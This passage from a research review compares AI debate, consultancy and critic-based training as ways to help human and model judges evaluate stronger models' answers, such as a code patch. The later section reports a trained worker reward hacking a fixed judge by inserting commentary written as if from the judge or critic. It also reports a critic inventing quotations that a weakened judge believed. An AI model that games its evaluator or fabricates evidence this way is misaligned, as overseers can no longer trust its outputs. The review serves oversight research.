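Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a larger comparison with models in every role. Gemini Pro 1.5 advised judges that were usually weaker, on nine sets of questions covering reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images. In consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, while in debate it only read the advisers' arguments. Debate nevertheless led to more correct verdicts than consultancy on every set. It clearly beat unaided judging only when the advisers could read a text that the judge couldn't, and it had little or no advantage on the other tasks.

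Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a lone adviser is a weak competitor to debate when it has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also let it choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a real assistant behaves. Although the judge could ask questions, it was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. A reward based on these verdicts would not train a worker to answer correctly, because right and wrong answers would receive the same reward on average. In debates where one side could choose its answer, the judge did slightly worse than with a lone adviser when that side was right, but much better when it was wrong.

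### The same debate with and without replies

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the clearest test of whether an evaluator benefits from being able to reply. They recruited and trained 30 people and kept 21 as judges. Each judge received 47 hard questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Each question came with two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

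GPT-4-Turbo played the advisers without being trained for the role. It wrote 16 versions of each message and then picked the most persuasive. The advisers could read the story, and a tool marked each quotation that matched it exactly. Every exchange lasted three rounds. The researchers used four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who commented or asked questions | Who gave the verdict |
|---|---|---|
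| Static debate | Nobody | A person who read the transcript |
| Interactive debate | The person judging | The same person |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | A person who read the transcript |
| Interactive consultancy | The person judging | The same person |

In the interactive debate, the judge could comment after a round, for example to ask one adviser about a gap in its account, and both advisers saw the comment before writing again. Human judges were right in 88% of debates, whether or not they could comment. They were right in 78% of consultancies, and a group that saw only the questions scored 60%. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static and interactive versions.

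Khan and colleagues were surprised to find no benefit from interaction, since comments let a judge direct the debate toward whatever she is least sure about. Their 953 judgments come to roughly 240 per arrangement, so chance could hide a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but provides little evidence about a small one. Researchers would need about 1,600 judgments per arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 88% to 91%.

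The opponent may also have raised the questions that the judge would have asked. An adviser who defends the correct answer has a strong reason to do so, and can read the story to find those questions. In a consultancy, only the judge will raise them, so replies could matter more there. The experiment can't settle this, because its static consultancy also included questions, written by GPT-4-Turbo. It found no significant difference between those and questions from a person.

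Interaction did not help language models acting as judges either. On a larger set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo comment on the debates in the person's place, and the judging models' accuracy fell slightly.

The best evidence in favor of questions comes from a test that varied the number of rounds from one to six, again with models as judges. In consultancy, accuracy increased with more rounds, and advisers became less persuasive whichever answer they defended. Khan and colleagues suspect that asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the advisers. But a longer consultancy also contains more arguments and quotations, so the questions may not explain all of the increase. In debate, additional rounds did not help, and the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became much less accurate after the second. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the number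 of turns had little effect on the results.

### Why the replies did not help

Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts and recorded what caused each one. The table shows some of these causes. The columns don't add up to 100%, partly because a verdict could have several causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of the adviser defending the wrong answer | 74% | – |
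| Judge trusted that adviser without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Adviser defending the correct answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Adviser defending the correct answer did not properly answer the opponent | – | 26% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Adviser defending the correct answer did not address the judge's question | 3% | 5% |

In consultancy, the judges usually asked for contrary evidence, but the adviser quoted only passages that supported its answer. The judge therefore couldn't tell whether any contrary passages existed. Follow-up questions help little when the adviser has no reason to answer them fully and the judge can't check the text herself.

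In debate, the story often contained the decisive quotation, but the adviser who needed it didn't use it. A judge who hadn't read the story couldn't know the quotation existed, so she was unlikely to ask for it.

The engineer can read and run the code, so follow-up questions can direct her to evidence that she checks herself. In Khan and colleagues' static and interactive comparisons, the judges could verify only quotations, using a tool. The results may therefore underestimate how useful replies could be in a patch review, though they give no direct evidence that replies would help.

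Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire after one of the earlier trials, 44% thought that more than three rounds of debate would be useful. They may have been right, and the rounds experiment may not have shown the benefit because it used models as judges. But evaluators may feel that more discussion helps when it doesn't, so a developer shouldn't rely on their impressions to decide how long a review should last.

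### Longer text, better evidence or an opponent

An evaluator who has a conversation usually also reads more, sees more evidence and spends more time. Khan and colleagues' other tests help separate these effects.

Argument length clearly affected model judges but had little apparent effect on human judges. When GPT-4-Turbo judged, debaters won more often if they wrote 200 or 300 words per argument instead of 100, even though the longer arguments were not more truthful. One of the trials with people used some arguments of 80–110 words and others of 300–350. Across all the trials with people, which also varied the models and prompts, accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%. For the main test, the researchers limited every transcript to 900 words by allowing a lone consultant 300 words per message and each debater 150, so debate's ten-point lead over consultancy doesn't come from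 having more to read.

Model judges were less accurate without quotations in both debate and consultancy, because an adviser defending the wrong answer could more easily invent a story. They were more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. People seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since 81% of those who filled in the questionnaire said they relied mostly on the quotations.

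For the pharmacy patch, this suggests asking the assistant for file names, lines of code and tests that anyone can run, with as little advocacy as possible. It could supply these in one message. A conversation is better only if the engineer needs to see the first piece of evidence before she knows what to ask for next.

The effect of more time is less clear, but adding a second evaluator seems to be a good use of it. Khan and colleagues combined verdicts on the same question from up to six people, giving more weight to confident verdicts. Accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This gain is larger than any benefit from interaction that their experiment could have missed. Combining verdicts takes several times as much human work, but the evaluators can work in parallel without waiting for replies.

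A developer can also save effort by leaving some questions undecided. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the static debates remained, and the judges were right in 94% of those. The engineer could similarly score the patches she is sure about and use conversation only for the rest. No experiment in this section tested whether conversation helps more on the patches she is unsure about.

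### Human judges and newer models

The advisers in Khan and colleagues' study date from 2023, and newer ones might be better at answering questions or at misleading the people who ask them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 with instructions but no training for the task. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as "mirror life", and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. Each person picked a statement, read three rounds of debate with at most 100 words per message, and then picked again. The study collected 507 human judgments.

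About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. This design can show whether debate corrects people who are wrong or misleads people who are right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| One adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate, with several judges and a weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |

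The gains in the first and last rows are statistically significant evidence that a debate can correct people who don't take part in it, although 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related subjects, but the reported p-value for that row is 1.0, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

The contrast between debate and the lone adviser is weaker than it appears. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the lone-adviser group. With groups that small, chance could easily produce a nine-point gap in the final scores.

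In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 discussed factual claims with either one AI adviser or two opposed ones. The judges could not consult the underlying scientific articles. The title states the paper's conclusion about debate, but because both groups could converse with their advisers, the study tests the effect of the number of advisers rather than the ability to reply.

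Model judges benefited less consistently than people in Carro and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Both models started with much higher scores than the human participants, who had to rely more on the advisers. A developer who tests an assistant on model judges could therefore misjudge its value to an engineer, whether or not the test shows an improvement.

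### Training the advisers

All the advisers so far worked from prompts, but training could make an adviser more helpful or just more convincing. Khan and colleagues imitated some of the effect of training by having advisers write several versions of each message, choosing the most persuasive, and varying the number of versions. Choosing from more versions made debates more informative, because the adviser with the correct answer gained more than its opponent. In consultancy, advisers with the wrong answer gained more than those with the correct one, and the judge became less accurate.

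*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a similar pattern when models were trained for their roles. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to win debates against copies of itself. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate when they read the model's debates from after the training than from before it, even though the training never used the correct answers. Training a lone adviser to convince the judge produced no such improvement.

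Arnesen and colleagues also tried giving the judge two advisers who argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. As *Confirmation bias* notes, this was the strongest alternative to debate that they tested. Much of debate's benefit may therefore come from the judge seeing a case for each side. In a patch review, this setup would use one fresh copy of the assistant to argue that the patch is safe and another to argue that it isn't, with no conversation.

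These results fit the earlier argument about approval rewards and suggest that an opponent who can expose mistakes weakens the incentive to mislead. In both studies, though, the researchers told the advisers which answers to defend, and a developer would not normally order an assistant to defend a wrong answer.

### Measuring the worker that learns from the verdicts

The purpose of helping an evaluator is to train a better worker, but nearly all of these studies measure only the evaluator's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a worker and an assistant together and then measured the worker.

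The worker solved competition-style mathematics problems. The assistant, a critic, read each solution and wrote up to 150 words about it, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge stayed fixed during training, while a single model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned to be both worker and critic. If the judge voted on a solution eight times and accepted it six times, the worker received a reward of 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers did not use the correct answers in training, only to measure accuracy on new problems.

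| Source of the worker's reward | Training runs | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads the trained critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between judging alone and knowing the answers, or about 45%. The size of this gain is uncertain because there were few runs. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

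The difference later in training was more important. Without a critic, the worker learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included commentary written as if by the judge or the critic. Accuracy stayed near its peak when a critic was used. A developer who can't check the answers would not know when to stop training before accuracy fell, so a method that avoids this collapse is worth more than the extra two points suggest.

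The critic was not especially honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but received more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely did so. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge in another test, by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. The worker still became more accurate, perhaps because a correct solution remained its best defense.

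Letting the worker answer the critic helped when the judge was weakened. The solution, critique and rebuttal were then all rewarded based on a single verdict. To divide the credit among them, the training procedure sampled several alternatives to one randomly chosen message and continued each to a verdict, much as REFUEL does with chatbots. With this version, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was with a critique alone. Early trials with the normal judge showed no benefit from the rebuttal.

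This is the closest known experiment to training an assistant on a conversation-level reward and then measuring the worker trained on the resulting verdicts. But it included no conversation with the evaluator. The judge asked no questions and the critic sent a single message, so the critic faced a one-step problem for each solution. Models also filled every role, and the tasks were in mathematics, which has definite answers, whereas a patch can be wrong in ways that no answer key lists.

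No published study appears to have trained an assistant over several turns to help evaluators and also trained a worker on the evaluators' verdicts. Zhou and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues, trained assistants over several turns, but for users with tasks of their own. Khan and colleagues let people reply to advisers while judging, but trained neither the advisers nor a worker on the verdicts.

In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the worker fixed and rewarded the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, a form of the agreement reward. The critic improved slowly, but the same model quickly became fairly good at classifying solutions when training rewarded its own verdict. It could therefore learn to recognize a mistake more easily than to convince the judge of one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change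 its mind. Replies might be useful here, because the judge could tell the critic which step it still believed, and the critic could then address that step. This might speed up the critic's learning or teach it more effective ways to mislead, but neither possibility has been tested.
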